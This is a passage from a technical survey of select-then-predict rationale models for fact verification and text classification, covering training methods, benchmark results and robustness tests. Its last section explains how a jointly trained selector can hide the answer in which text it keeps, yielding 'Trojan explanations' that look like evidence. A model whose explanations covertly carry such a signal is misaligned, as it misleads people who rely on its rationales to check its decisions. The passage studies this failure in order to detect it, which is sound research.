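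Schuster and colleagues built a test on which such clues are useless. For each original pair of claim and evidence, they wrote a second pair that has the same label but states a contrary fact, and then combined the two pairs crosswise:

| | "Timothy Simon Roth … is an English actor and director" | "Timothy Simon Roth … is an American actor and director" |
|---|---|---|
| "Tim Roth is an English actor" | supported | refuted |
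| "Tim Roth is an American actor" | refuted | supported |

Every claim appears once with each label, so a model that ignores the evidence cannot do better than chance. The full test, symmetric FEVER, has 956 pairs. BERT scored 86.2% on ordinary supported and refuted claims but only 58.3% on the newly written pairs. Two annotators agreed with the intended labels for 94% of the new pairs they checked.

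Glockner and colleagues ran their own models on 717 of these symmetric pairs. Full-context BERT had an average F1 of 64.5%, the one-sentence model 65.1%, and the one-sentence model trained on gold rationales 67.8%. The difference between the first two is too small to matter, so selecting a sentence evidently does not make a model use it. The gain from gold rationales is larger, but that model's scores had a standard deviation of 3.7 points across the three training runs, so the improvement is uncertain.

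Training methods that discount clues in the claim have had somewhat clearer effects. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) lists results for one that raised BERT's accuracy on symmetric FEVER from 56.5% to 66.3% but lowered its accuracy on ordinary FEVER by 1.5 points. Models other than BERT can also learn to rely on clues in the claim. According to *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026), a model trained from scratch on FEVER learned the link between claims and labels almost perfectly but struggled to extract the same information from the evidence alone.

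Glockner and colleagues conclude that rationales made of units smaller than sentences may help in such cases. This is plausible if the model relies on the wrong part of the evidence sentence. But the clues, such as "did not", are in the claim, and the method masks only the document, so selecting fewer words of evidence would not remove them.

*Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (Popovič and Färber, 2025) presents JEDI, a model that selects units between words and sentences in length. JEDI marks the spans of a premise that each state one fact and compares each span with the hypothesis. It predicts a contradiction only if at least one span contradicts the hypothesis and its initial prediction for the whole premise-hypothesis pair is also contradiction. JEDI was considerably more robust on unfamiliar and adversarial examples than models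 trained only to mark rationales. However, unlike Glockner and colleagues' model, it does not compute the label from the selected text alone, because it processes the entire premise before extracting spans.

### Questions that should need several sentences

In MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, a model reads a passage and a question and decides whether a proposed answer is true or false. Its gold rationales always contain at least two sentences. For the question "What are we seeing when we see lightning?" and the answer "The discharge of electrons", the model needs both the sentence stating that the electrons are discharged and the next one, which states that this is what we see as lightning.

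A model restricted to one sentence nearly matched full-context BERT, with 66.8% accuracy compared with 67.7%, even though the restriction should make it do badly. Always choosing the more common label would give 57.2%. The result varied between training runs, and in one of the three the model never selected an annotated sentence.

Glockner and colleagues used the selected sentences to find out how this was possible. The model had selected an annotated sentence in 79.4% of the cases where it correctly answered "true", but in only 36.2% of those where it correctly answered "false". It seemed to look for support for the answer and to answer "false" if it found none.

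Full-context BERT behaved similarly. When Glockner and colleagues deleted all the annotated evidence from the passages and retested the model, it still recognised 81.8% of the false answers but only 28.4% of the true ones. A correct "false" label from this model therefore doesn't show that it found evidence against the answer.

The choice of sentence largely followed word overlap. When the model answered "true", the sentence it had selected usually shared many words with the proposed answer, while overlap with the question mattered less. To test how well word overlap alone would perform, Glockner and colleagues built a simple classifier that selected the sentence with the most words in common with the question and answer, counting answer words more heavily, and then predicted the label from the two overlap counts. Its F1 was 58.1%, compared with 67.3% for full-context BERT.

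They also sorted the test questions by how many of three one-sentence models had answered them correctly. Full-context BERT had an F1 of 93.3% on the 2,314 questions that all three got right and 11.8% on the 641 that all three got wrong. A score that far below chance suggests that the same misleading clues led both kinds of model to wrong answers. There is little sign that BERT successfully combined information from several sentences on the hard questions.

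Training on gold rationales raised the share of correct "false" answers with an annotated sentence from 36.2% to 80.3%, but overall accuracy rose by only about two points. The model had learned to show a sentence that it did not need for its answer. Glockner and colleagues therefore consider rationales learned without such training more trustworthy, even though they match human choices less often.

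### Film reviews

The method failed on a third dataset, where the task is to decide whether a film review is positive or negative. Without gold rationales, the one-sentence model had an accuracy of 60.6%, compared with 90.1% for full-context BERT and 50% for guessing. With gold rationales, it reached 85.8%.

A FEVER document normally contains evidence for a claim or against it, but not both, whereas a film review usually discusses good and bad points. One negative review praises the acting for several sentences, calling one performance "powerful", before saying that "the film ultimately fails". Someone who saw only one of the earlier sentences would call the review positive.

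Because the review as a whole is negative, training pushes every sentence that has some weight towards "negative", including the praise. The model can learn to treat praise as negative or to have little confidence in sentences that contain it. Either way, it gets worse at recognising positive reviews. It correctly identified 93% of negative reviews but only 32% of positive ones. In a favourable review of *Primary Colors*, a satire about an American presidential election, it chose the fragment "so really it's scary" and predicted "negative".

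The dataset is also small, with 1,600 training reviews, and the reviews are long, but Glockner and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the model's design. A model that must judge from one sentence cannot weigh sentences against each other, so it suits tasks where a single sentence can provide enough evidence.

### What an isolated sentence leaves out

A sentence that settles a claim can still be unclear on its own. In one of Schuster and colleagues' examples, the claim is "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers" and the evidence is "He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons". The evidence refutes the claim only if "he" is Magic Johnson. FEVER annotators knew which page a sentence came from and could use the page's title to identify "he", but the dataset does not record when they did. A model that receives only the claim and the sentence cannot determine who "he" is.

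Glockner and colleagues acknowledge that this limitation is hard to fix, because the method's faithfulness depends on withholding everything except the selected sentence. They recommend always showing users that sentence in its original context.

Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026), in *From Articles to Premises*, measured how missing context affects models' verdicts on claims. From articles by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, they took sentences that link to sources and asked language models to judge the claims from them. They then had a language model rewrite each sentence to make sense alone, for example by replacing "he" with a name. With the rewritten sentences, average F1 for deciding whether a claim was mostly true or mostly false rose by 4 to 7 percentage points across six models. The rewriting model had seen the whole article and the claim, so part of the gain may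 come from other details it added. A rewritten sentence is also no longer an extract, so a reader who wants to check it must go back to the original.

*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) checks whether a source supports text written by a language model. It numbers the sentences of the source, and a language model returns the numbers of the relevant ones, which ensures that the evidence is never invented. The model that gives the verdict receives the passage containing these sentences or a summary, because a sentence such as "He served as its CEO from 2006-2010" could be about anyone when read alone. The added context makes the verdict better informed, but the verdict may depend on text outside the selected sentences.

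Some claims need a second piece of evidence. Glockner and colleagues tested a version of their model that could select two sentences. It did so about half the time on MultiRC when trained on gold rationales, but in at most 1.3% of cases in the other settings. They attribute this partly to how the model combined sentences. BERT processed each sentence separately, because running it on every combination would have taken too much memory.

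*Minimal Evidence Group Identification for Claim Verification* (2024) redefines the task for such claims as finding the smallest group of passages that together fully support the claim. If passages 1 and 3 contain the same information and passage 2 supplies the rest, then passages 1 and 2 are a correct answer, and so are passages 2 and 3. For the Crawford claim, this definition would accept either of the two sentences about her marriages but not both together.

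### Later verifiers

Some recent systems still judge sentences one at a time. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), Lakshmi Narayanan P, Narenkarthik K and Naren Kumar C retrieved the five most relevant sentences for each of 2,035 scientific and clinical claims. They used DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, trained on NLI and FEVER data, to compare each sentence with the claim separately. In preliminary tests with only supported and contradicted claims, using just the most relevant sentence gave an F1 of 57.1%, while combining the judgements of all five, weighted by relevance, gave 72.4%.

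On the full benchmark, which includes claims with too little evidence, DeBERTa judged each sentence separately and had an F1 of only 31.6%. Qwen3 8B, a language model that read the five sentences together, scored 79.4%. Most of the gap came from the rule for combining DeBERTa's judgements, which compared only the evidence for and against the claim and ignored how often the model had answered "neutral". The system misjudged 978 of the 1,025 claims that had too little evidence. In one case, 97% of the weighted probability was neutral, but the system answered "support" because of the small remainder. On the part of the benchmark where every claim was either supported or contradicted, DeBERTa's accuracy was 74%, within the language models' range of 70–78%.

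Adding a third label, "not enough information", would cause a related difficulty for Glockner and colleagues' model. Most sentences in a document are irrelevant to a given claim. If the model confidently assigned this label to just one of them, that sentence's logit could exceed that of the real evidence.

Other systems read everything and then list their evidence. In *Veri-R1*, He, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to search for evidence and return a label with a list of supporting items. The training rewarded correct labels and accurate lists. For supported and refuted claims, a correct label earned its full reward only if the list included all the gold evidence, and nothing if it included half or less. On a selection of FEVER claims, training raised the share for which a model with 3 billion parameters gave both the correct label and the correct evidence from 19.0%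 to 49.1%. GPT-4o, a much larger model without this training, scored 41.1%. The smaller model's label accuracy rose much less, from 62.8% to 69.6%. As with gold rationales on MultiRC, the training mainly improved the match with human evidence, and the model may also have used passages that it read but didn't list.

Naming the right passage does not guarantee the right verdict either. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, gave a 9-billion-parameter model up to eight passages per claim, taken from small collections of annotated evidence. The model judged 81% of FEVER claims correctly. Across three datasets, it wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence supported or refuted. It had received all the annotated evidence for 33 of them.

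One of these claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The model was given a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. It marked the sentence as refuting the claim and reasoned that the claim was false, but gave "supported" as its verdict. An automatic check found no passage marked as supporting, so it changed the verdict to "not enough information". When the same system had to search the full source collections, including all of Wikipedia for FEVER claims, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

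## Learned masks over sentences or words

Glockner and colleagues' model scores each sentence in isolation and does not select individual words. A more flexible design trains two networks together, a selector and a predictor. The selector gives each sentence or word a probability of being kept, and the predictor labels the remaining text. Both networks can learn from the correct labels alone, but the all-or-nothing choice to keep or drop each sentence or word makes this difficult.

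### Sampling words from beer reviews

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) tested this design on online beer reviews whose writers had rated look, smell and palate. A good rationale for a five-star look rating would be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

During training, the program draws a mask at random from the selector's probabilities, so it keeps a word with a probability of 0.3 in about 30% of draws. The predictor estimates the rating from the kept words, and the program calculates a cost:

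cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (number of words kept) + λ₂ × (number of switches between kept and dropped words)

The λ₁ term favours short rationales, and the λ₂ term favours unbroken phrases over scattered words.

The goal is to minimise the average cost over all possible masks, but a review of average length, 145 words, has about 4 × 10⁴³ of them. Lei and colleagues therefore used REINFORCE, a method that estimates from a few sampled masks how to adjust the selector. With p(m) for the probability of mask m, it rests on this identity:

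gradient of Σ p(m) cost(m) = Σ p(m) × cost(m) × gradient of ln p(m)

The gradient is the direction that increases a quantity fastest, so training moves the selector the opposite way. The right-hand side is an average over masks, so it can be estimated by sampling.

Lei and colleagues tested their model on about 1,000 beer reviews in which annotators had marked what each sentence was about. Of the words the model selected to explain the look rating, 96.3% came from sentences about look. The figures were 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. An attention-based model that selected similar amounts of text scored 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3%. The test is lenient, because any word in the right sentence counts, even "the". Ratings for different aspects of a beer usually rise and fall together, which can lead a model to cite the smell to explain a rating of the look. Lei and colleagues therefore trained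 on reviews where the ratings were less correlated.

### Why sampled training is unstable

In an invented example, the selector keeps each word in "Crawford married four times" with probability p = 0.5, and training draws two masks. Each word has a score, and a higher score means a higher p. REINFORCE lowers a kept word's score by the loss times (1 − p) and raises a dropped word's score by the loss times p.

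| Words kept | Cost | Change to the score of "married" |
|---|---|---|
| "married four" | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| "Crawford", "times" | 1.2 | +0.6 |

The average change is +0.25, which correctly makes "married" more likely. But if training had drawn only the better mask, "married" would have become less likely, because REINFORCE reduces the probability of any sampled mask with a positive loss. The estimate is right on average but can be badly wrong for a small sample. Subtracting the average loss of 0.7 from both losses would make the change +0.25 for each mask. Lei and colleagues suggest similar techniques to make training more stable.

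REINFORCE also uses a single loss for the whole mask. If a mask contains "four" and nine useless words, all ten receive the same credit for a correct prediction, and only sampling more masks can reveal which word mattered.

The two networks also depend on each other, which Dai and Goebel call a "chicken and egg" problem. The predictor cannot learn the task from useless selections, and the selector gets useful feedback only from a competent predictor. If the predictor adapts to poor selections early in training, its predictions improve, which reinforces the selector's poor selections.

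### A penalty that sets the selection rate

Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, applied the two-network design to sentences, using BERT for both networks. Their training objective comes from the information bottleneck, the principle that a good summary Z of an input X contains little information about X but a lot about the label Y. Mutual information, written I(X; Z), measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The aim is to minimise

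β I(X; Z) − I(Z; Y)

where β sets the importance of compression. Neither term can be calculated directly, so the derivation replaces each with a bound that can.

I(Z; Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y before seeing the selection Z, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The starting uncertainty is fixed, and the predictor's average loss is at least as large as the remaining uncertainty, so reducing the loss raises a lower bound on I(Z; Y).

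I(X; Z) is the KL divergence between the distribution of selections for one input and the distribution of selections over all inputs, averaged over inputs. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The distribution over all inputs is unknown, but replacing it with a fixed one cannot lower the average. This gives an upper bound on I(X; Z) that training can reduce.

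Paranjape and colleagues choose a fixed distribution that keeps every sentence with the same probability π. If θⱼ is the selector's probability for sentence j, the objective becomes

loss = average of −ln q(y | m ⊙ x) + β Σⱼ KL(θⱼ, π)

KL(θ, π) = θ ln(θ / π) + (1 − θ) ln((1 − θ) / (1 − π))

Here q is the probability that the predictor assigns to the correct label y after the mask m removes part of the input x, and the average is over sampled masks. The derivation also produces a term that depends on the input text. This term is dropped as a constant, which assumes that a sentence's selection probability is unrelated to how common its text is.

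If the target rate π is 0.1 and the selector gives a sentence a probability of 0.4, the penalty is

0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.1) + 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.9) ≈ 0.555 − 0.243 ≈ 0.31 nats

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. The penalty is zero for a selection probability of exactly 0.1, 0.11 nats for a probability of 0 and 2.30 nats for a probability of 1. It therefore pulls probabilities towards the target from both sides, whereas Lei and colleagues' length penalty always favours fewer words. In tests on MultiRC with a target of 25%, a model trained with the KL penalty kept 26% of sentences on average, while one trained with a length penalty that applied only above the target kept 11%.

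The penalty makes rationales short only because π is low. A mask that keeps every sentence is the same for all inputs, so it carries no information about them, even though the predictor receives the whole text. Paranjape and colleagues recommend setting π to the share of text that human annotators mark, or tuning it.

The pull towards π can be strong. Suppose one sentence settles a claim, and the predictor's loss is 0.10 with that sentence and 0.69 (the loss from guessing between two labels) without it. With π at 0.2 and β at 1, the settings for FEVER, the total loss is lowest when the decisive sentence has a probability of only 0.31 and the irrelevant ones have 0.20. The raw probability is therefore a poor guide to how much a sentence matters, but this need not cause errors, because at test time the program ranks the sentences and keeps the top 20%.

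### Gumbel-Softmax sampling

Paranjape and colleagues found REINFORCE "quite unstable" and used Gumbel-Softmax sampling instead. Neural networks normally learn by calculating how a tiny change in each internal number would affect the loss. This does not work for a choice between 0 and 1, which either flips or stays the same. Gumbel-Softmax replaces the choice with a number that can change gradually:

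1. Take the logarithms of the probabilities of keeping and dropping the sentence.
2. Add a separate random number to each, drawn from a bell-like but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution. Picking the larger total would keep the sentence exactly as often as its probability requires.
3. Instead of picking, subtract the total for "drop" from the total for "keep", divide by a temperature τ, and convert the result to a number between 0 and 1.

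For a sentence with a 0.4 probability of being kept, the logarithms are −0.92 for keeping and −0.51 for dropping. If the random numbers are 1.0 and 0.2, the totals are 0.08 and −0.31, which differ by about 0.39. The mask value is then 0.52 when τ is 5, 0.64 when τ is 0.7 and 0.98 when τ is 0.1.

Once the random numbers are fixed, a slightly higher probability always produces a slightly higher mask value, so training can calculate how each sentence's probability affects the loss. REINFORCE uses only the loss for the whole mask. The disadvantage of the continuous values is that one such as 0.64 lets part of a sentence through during training, while the finished model uses only zeros and ones.

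Paranjape and colleagues kept the temperature τ at 0.7. Dai and Goebel, who describe Gumbel-Softmax as a standard component of such models, lowered it from 5 to 0.1 during training. They also rounded each mask value to 0 or 1 before passing the text to the predictor, so it never trained on partly masked tokens. They ignored the rounding only when calculating updates to the selector. With this method, BERT classified 91.2% of film reviews correctly from about 10% of their tokens, compared with 91.4% from the full text.

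### Results with and without gold rationales

On the two-label version of FEVER, Paranjape and colleagues obtained these F1 scores, averaged over five training runs:

| Model | Label F1 | Rationale F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-context BERT | 89.5 | – |
| Length penalty with a target | 83.3 | 41.6 |
| KL penalty | 84.7 | 42.7 |
| Trained on gold rationales for 25% of examples | 88.8 | 63.9 |
| Predictor that receives the gold rationales | 91.8 | – |

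Without gold rationales, the KL model's label F1 was 4.8 points below that of full-context BERT. Poor sentence selection probably caused the gap, because a predictor given the gold rationales did better than full-context BERT. Training with gold rationales for a quarter of the examples closed most of the gap. That version replaced the KL penalty with a loss for missing the annotated sentences, so its score of 88.8 is not evidence that the penalty works.

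The rationale scores understate how well the model selects evidence. The model read at most ten sentences and kept a fifth of them. If it keeps two sentences of equal length and annotators marked only one, F1 cannot exceed 67%, even when the model keeps the marked one.

Glockner and colleagues' simpler model, also without gold rationales, came closer to full-context BERT on FEVER. Training two networks together therefore showed no advantage on claims that one sentence can settle. It did show an advantage on film reviews, where the KL model kept 40% of the sentences and had a label F1 of 84.0%, compared with the one-sentence model's accuracy of 60.6%.

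Paranjape and colleagues also trained word masks with the same objective, but only on film reviews and MultiRC. On the reviews, label F1 was 93.5% with words and 84.0% with sentences. On MultiRC, it was 65.6% with words and 62.1% with sentences. The word version also used a different network, BERT combined with an LSTM, so the choice of unit may not explain the improvement. They left out e-SNLI because its examples contain only one or two sentences, its annotators marked words, and its answers often require common sense. Their results therefore provide no evidence about NLI.

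Some of the model's FEVER errors came from the wording of the evidence. The claim "Unforced labor is a reason for human trafficking" is false, and the passage describes trafficking for forced labour. The model answered "supported", probably because it treated "forced" and "unforced" as equivalent. A correct sentence mask would not have prevented this error.

### Inserting distracting sentences

If a selector can leave out irrelevant text, the predictor should be harder to mislead. Chen and colleagues tested this idea by inserting a sentence into each test input without changing the correct label. No model had seen such insertions in training. There were three kinds:

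- a random sequence of words;
- a random sentence from Wikipedia;
- a misleading sentence that resembled the claim, question or review.

For the FEVER claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", the misleading sentence was "Jason Bourne was unmarried". For a positive beer review, it was "The tea looks horrible".

They compared full-context BERT with two select-then-predict models: Paranjape and colleagues' KL model and SPECTRA (2021), which computes a mask of limited length without random sampling. Adding random words or Wikipedia sentences lowered scores by only about 1–2 points. The table shows scores before and after misleading sentences were inserted, averaged over insertions at the beginning and the end. Scores are F1 for SQuAD, where the model must find the answer to a question in a passage, and accuracy for the other datasets.

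| Dataset | Text kept | Full-context BERT | KL model | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 40% of sentences | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC | 20% of sentences | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD | 70% of sentences | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer reviews | 10% of words | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel reviews | 15% of words | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

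After the insertion, the select-then-predict models' scores fell less than full-context BERT's on every dataset except hotel reviews, but their final scores were not always higher. Full-context BERT scored highest on SQuAD, and all three models were within a point of each other on MultiRC. The clearest benefits were on beer reviews and, for the KL model, on FEVER.

The study used sentence masks only in the FEVER, MultiRC and SQuAD tests, and word masks only in the review tests. These tests also differed in their tasks, their misleading sentences and the share of text kept, so the study cannot show whether selecting sentences or selecting words makes a model more robust. The large benefit on beer reviews and the large loss on hotel reviews both occurred with word masks, so the choice between sentences and words does not determine the outcome alone.

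How often the KL model selected an inserted adjective depended heavily on the adjective. When Chen and colleagues added "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean" to hotel reviews, the model selected the adjective 98.5% of the time, compared with 50% for "old" or "new". On beer reviews, it selected "horrible" or "fabulous" in an inserted sentence about tea only 20.5% of the time. The hotel task was to judge cleanliness, and the selector had apparently learned to pick words about cleanliness regardless of what they described.

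On SQuAD, the KL model's F1 also depended on where the misleading sentence was inserted, falling from 77.1% to 40.9% when it came first but only to 72.1% when it came last. Full-context BERT was also more vulnerable to insertions at the beginning. The models may have learned from their training data where in a passage answers tend to appear.

### Two measures of the selected text

Chen and colleagues also used two metrics to measure how the insertions changed the rationales. Gold rationale F1 measures how closely the selected text matches the human annotation. The attack capture rate is the share of the inserted text that ends up in the rationale, so a perfect selector would score zero.

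Capture rate means different things for sentence masks and word masks. A sentence mask captures all or none of an inserted sentence. A word mask that selects only "filthy" from "My car is very filthy" captures just a fifth of it, but that word can be enough to reverse the prediction. Neither capture rate nor gold rationale F1 measures the damage that a single word can do. On hotel reviews, the KL model's accuracy fell by almost 35 points, even though its capture rate was only 18.4% and its gold rationale F1 barely changed, from 23.5% to 22.6%.

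The link between selection and accuracy was clearer for sentence masks. The next table covers FEVER passages that begin with the misleading sentence. It compares the KL model trained only on labels with a version also trained on gold rationales. Percentages in brackets are shares of the test examples.

| Selected text includes | Accuracy without gold rationales | Accuracy with gold rationales |
|---|---|---|
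| Gold evidence only | 91.1% (32%) | 92.4% (11%) |
| Gold evidence and inserted sentence | 83.3% (34%) | 85.5% (77%) |
| Inserted sentence only | 73.6% (22%) | 74.1% (12%) |
| Neither | 77.7% (12%) | 68.0% (under 1%) |

Accuracy was highest when the model selected the evidence and avoided the inserted sentence. But even when it selected neither, the version without gold rationales was right in 77.7% of cases. It may have used clues in the claim or valid evidence that annotators had not marked.

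Training on gold rationales made the model select the inserted sentence more often, in 89% of cases instead of 56%. Such training teaches a selector to recognise sentences that resemble annotated evidence, and the misleading sentences closely resembled the claim. Gold rationales raised the KL model's scores on unaltered inputs on all three sentence datasets, but not on the altered ones:

| Dataset | Without gold rationales | With gold rationales |
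|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 87.8 → 82.6 | 90.2 → 81.4 |
| MultiRC | 65.4 → 63.6 | 68.7 → 63.7 |
| SQuAD | 77.1 → 56.5 | 86.5 → 56.5 |

Chen and colleagues got better results with a more direct remedy: they inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and trained the selector to reject them. On FEVER, the KL model trained this way scored 87.6% on unaltered passages and 87.0% on passages with misleading sentences inserted. This is a strong result because the Wikipedia sentences used in training were unrelated to the claims and much easier to recognise than the misleading ones.

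### Later robustness tests

A model can also keep the same prediction while changing the evidence it selects. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) describes an attack that adds text designed to shift the rationale without affecting the label. Existing models were highly vulnerable to it, and those built on BERT were generally more vulnerable than others. Neither training on human rationales nor training on misleading inputs prevented the shifts.

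Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, looked for weaknesses that do not depend on added text. They trained a selector to pick a random 10% of each beer review and trained a predictor on those fragments. The predictor reached about 95% accuracy on its training data. A predictor trained on full reviews scored only about 58% on the same fragments, which suggests that they contained little information about the rating. The first predictor had learned meaningless patterns and did poorly on new reviews.

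Liu and colleagues then trained an additional selector, the attacker, to choose words from a review that would make the predictor give the wrong label. It often succeeded against an ordinary select-then-predict model. To counter it, they added a loss that trains the predictor to give both labels equal probability when it receives the attacker's words. The attack success rate then fell to around 50%, about what random guessing would produce. When the models selected about 10% of the text, the rationale F1 for a beer's appearance also rose from 48.8% to 57.8%.

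These results concern word masks on reviews and do not show how the method would handle an inserted sentence or a FEVER claim. A successful attack is not always evidence of a meaningless pattern, since a positive review can contain real criticism.

In the same study, replacing an older recurrent network with BERT did not improve the rationales. The added loss combined with an existing method gave a rationale F1 of 57.7% for appearance with the recurrent network but 33.6% with BERT. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) also describes such models as producing poor rationales with pre-trained networks, and proposes a framework designed for these networks.

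### Newer training objectives

One possible reason for incomplete rationales is that the usual loss gives little reward for finding all the evidence. *Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the review "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much". Either half is enough to predict a positive label, so adding the other hardly reduces the loss. For example, raising the probability of the correct label from 0.50 to 0.95 reduces the loss by 0.64 nats, but raising it further to 0.99 reduces it by only 0.04.

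Their alternative rewards selections that produce a large internal representation in the network, measured by its vector norm. They reason that a network responds strongly to features it has learned to use and weakly to unfamiliar ones. On four text datasets, this objective produced better word rationales than the usual loss. However, it may favour text that the network can use in general over text that determined a particular label.

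*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) uses a single network to avoid the interdependence of selector and predictor. The network learns to classify the full text and, at the same time, gives each word a mask value between 0 and 1 for each label. The method then makes two copies of the text by blending words into a neutral background. One copy keeps the words with high mask values, and the other keeps the rest. Training adjusts the masks so that the network predicts the correct label from the first copy but not from the second. The classifier is not trained on these copies, so it cannot adapt to poor selections.

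This method is easier to train because it doesn't need random sampling, and it should preserve the accuracy of an ordinary classifier. But because the classifier receives the whole input, the method loses the main guarantee of a select-then-predict model.

Dai and Goebel keep that guarantee and improve small models by training them on a larger model's selection probabilities and predictions as well as the correct labels. On film reviews, this raised the accuracy of a very small BERT model from 86.3% to 89.2% with about 10% of the tokens. An ordinary classifier of the same size reached 87.7% with the full text. The smaller model may repeat the larger one's mistakes, since the correct labels do not indicate which words are good evidence.

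For very long texts, the unit can be larger than a sentence. In *MIL-BERT*, Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh (2026) usually split texts into overlapping passages of 256 tokens. In the version they used most, the highest-scoring passage for each label determines that label's score, much as one sentence determines the answer in Glockner and colleagues' model. To save memory, the program first scores every passage without storing the calculations needed for training, then reprocesses only the selected passages and learns from them. It can train on texts of nearly a million tokens.

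The model beat the best previous results for identifying the political bias of news outlets and for assigning trigger warnings to stories. On a collection of EU laws with more than 4,000 possible labels, it scored 69.2%, while an ordinary BERT classifier scored 73.1%. Cadigan and colleagues did not test it on fact verification or NLI. A passage of 256 tokens is also longer than many complete FEVER inputs, so a reader would still have to find the decisive sentence within it.

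## When the choice of text gives away the answer

In a select-then-predict model, the predictor receives only the text that the selector keeps. But the selector processes the full input, so its choice of what to keep can carry information about the text it discards. The predictor can then give the right answer from a rationale that contains no evidence.

### A code in words and a code in sentences

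Suppose every passage in a dataset contains at least one comma and one full stop. The selector reads the claim and the passage, works out the label, and keeps one comma if the evidence supports the claim or one full stop if it refutes the claim. The predictor learns to output "supported" for a comma and "refuted" for a full stop. For the claim about Joan Crawford's four marriages, the whole rationale would be a comma. This rationale would meet the usual standard for select-then-predict models, because the comma was the only part of the passage that the predictor received.

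The same trick works with whole sentences. The selector keeps the first sentence of the passage for "supported" and the second for "refuted", whatever they are about. This code is harder to spot because a sentence introducing Crawford as an actress may just look like weak evidence, whereas a reader who sees a lone comma can tell that something has gone wrong.

The predictor has to recognise which sentence it received. That is easy if the program replaces the other sentences with blanks. If the program deletes them, the wording can still help, since a Wikipedia article about a person usually opens with a full name and date of birth, while later sentences often begin with "she" or "he".

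Joint training can produce these codes without anyone designing them, because it adjusts both networks to lower one shared loss, and a one-comma rationale that always leads to the right label is both accurate and short. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved more generally that the best solutions for joint training select at most one unit per input if the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many selectable units as labels, and every extra unit adds to the penalty. With two labels, a passage of two sentences has enough units.

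### How much a selection can signal

A choice among n possible selections can carry up to log₂ n bits. One bit is enough to distinguish "supported" from "refuted", and 1.6 bits are enough for three labels. For a passage of five 20-word sentences, the limits are:

| The selector may keep | Possible selections | Maximum signal |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| Any set of sentences | 32 | 5 bits |
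| One word | 100 | 6.6 bits |
| One unbroken span of words | 5,050 | 12.3 bits |
| Any ten words | about 17 trillion | 44 bits |
| Any set of words | 2¹⁰⁰ | 100 bits |

Choosing one sentence out of five can convey about 2.3 bits, more than twice what a two-way label needs. Restricting the selector to whole sentences reduces how much its choice can reveal about the label, but the choice can still reveal something unless there is only one sentence to pick, as in a single-sentence SNLI premise.

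Selecting words still gives a selector more ways to encode the answer than selecting a sentence does. Jethani and colleagues show that a selector can use this freedom to encode the probability of each label, as well as which label is most likely. A selector can also hide a code among real evidence. For example, a ten-word rationale could contain nine relevant words and a comma that determines the predicted label, and most readers would ignore the comma. A one-sentence rationale has no room for an extra token like this, although a selector could still signal the label by choosing between two sentences that are both good evidence.

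### Signs of signalling in trained models

The clearest demonstration uses images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. Jethani and colleagues used them to test L2X, a 2018 method that trains a selector and a predictor together. L2X selected a single pixel per image, and its predictor identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. To test how well the selected pixels themselves identified the digit, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on images with pixels hidden at random. Because the hiding was unrelated to the digit, EVAL-X could not learn to infer the digit from which pixels were shown. Its accuracy on L2X's selections was 11.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

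Liu and colleagues show an example in which an ordinary select-then-predict model selected only a full stop from a beer review, yet correctly predicted the review's positive rating for appearance. They chose the example because it is striking, so it illustrates the cause of such cases but doesn't indicate how common they are. Full stops are equally common in positive and negative reviews. They become a clue only if the selector picks them more often from positive reviews, and the predictor's response then reinforces this pattern. Cleaning the dataset cannot prevent this, because the dataset doesn't contain the correlation.

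Jacovi and Goldberg, in their paper on social attribution, call such rationales "Trojan explanations" because they carry information in a way the reader would not expect. They describe codes based on the position of the selected text, on arbitrary links between tokens and labels, and on a "default class". In the default class code, the selector supplies evidence for one label and irrelevant text for the other, and the predictor outputs the second label when it finds no evidence for the first.

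To check whether the masks of trained systems carry such information, they trained new classifiers to predict a system's decisions from its mask alone, without seeing any words. For Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola's method, the classifiers predicted the decision correctly for 69.1% of film reviews, compared with 50% for guessing. For news articles with four possible topics, the figures were 41.4% and 25%.

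The news result is weaker than it looks because a mask has one entry per token, so it reveals the text's length, which may be related to topic. A classifier given only the full article's length and its counts of punctuation and capital letters also scored 41.4%. For the film reviews, the same features gave only 51.2%, so length probably cannot explain the 69.1%. That score could still have an innocent explanation, such as reviewers tending to put complaints near the end. Jacovi and Goldberg say that the experiment does not prove that the predictor used the signal. It shows that the design did not rule this out.

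### When the selector has already decided

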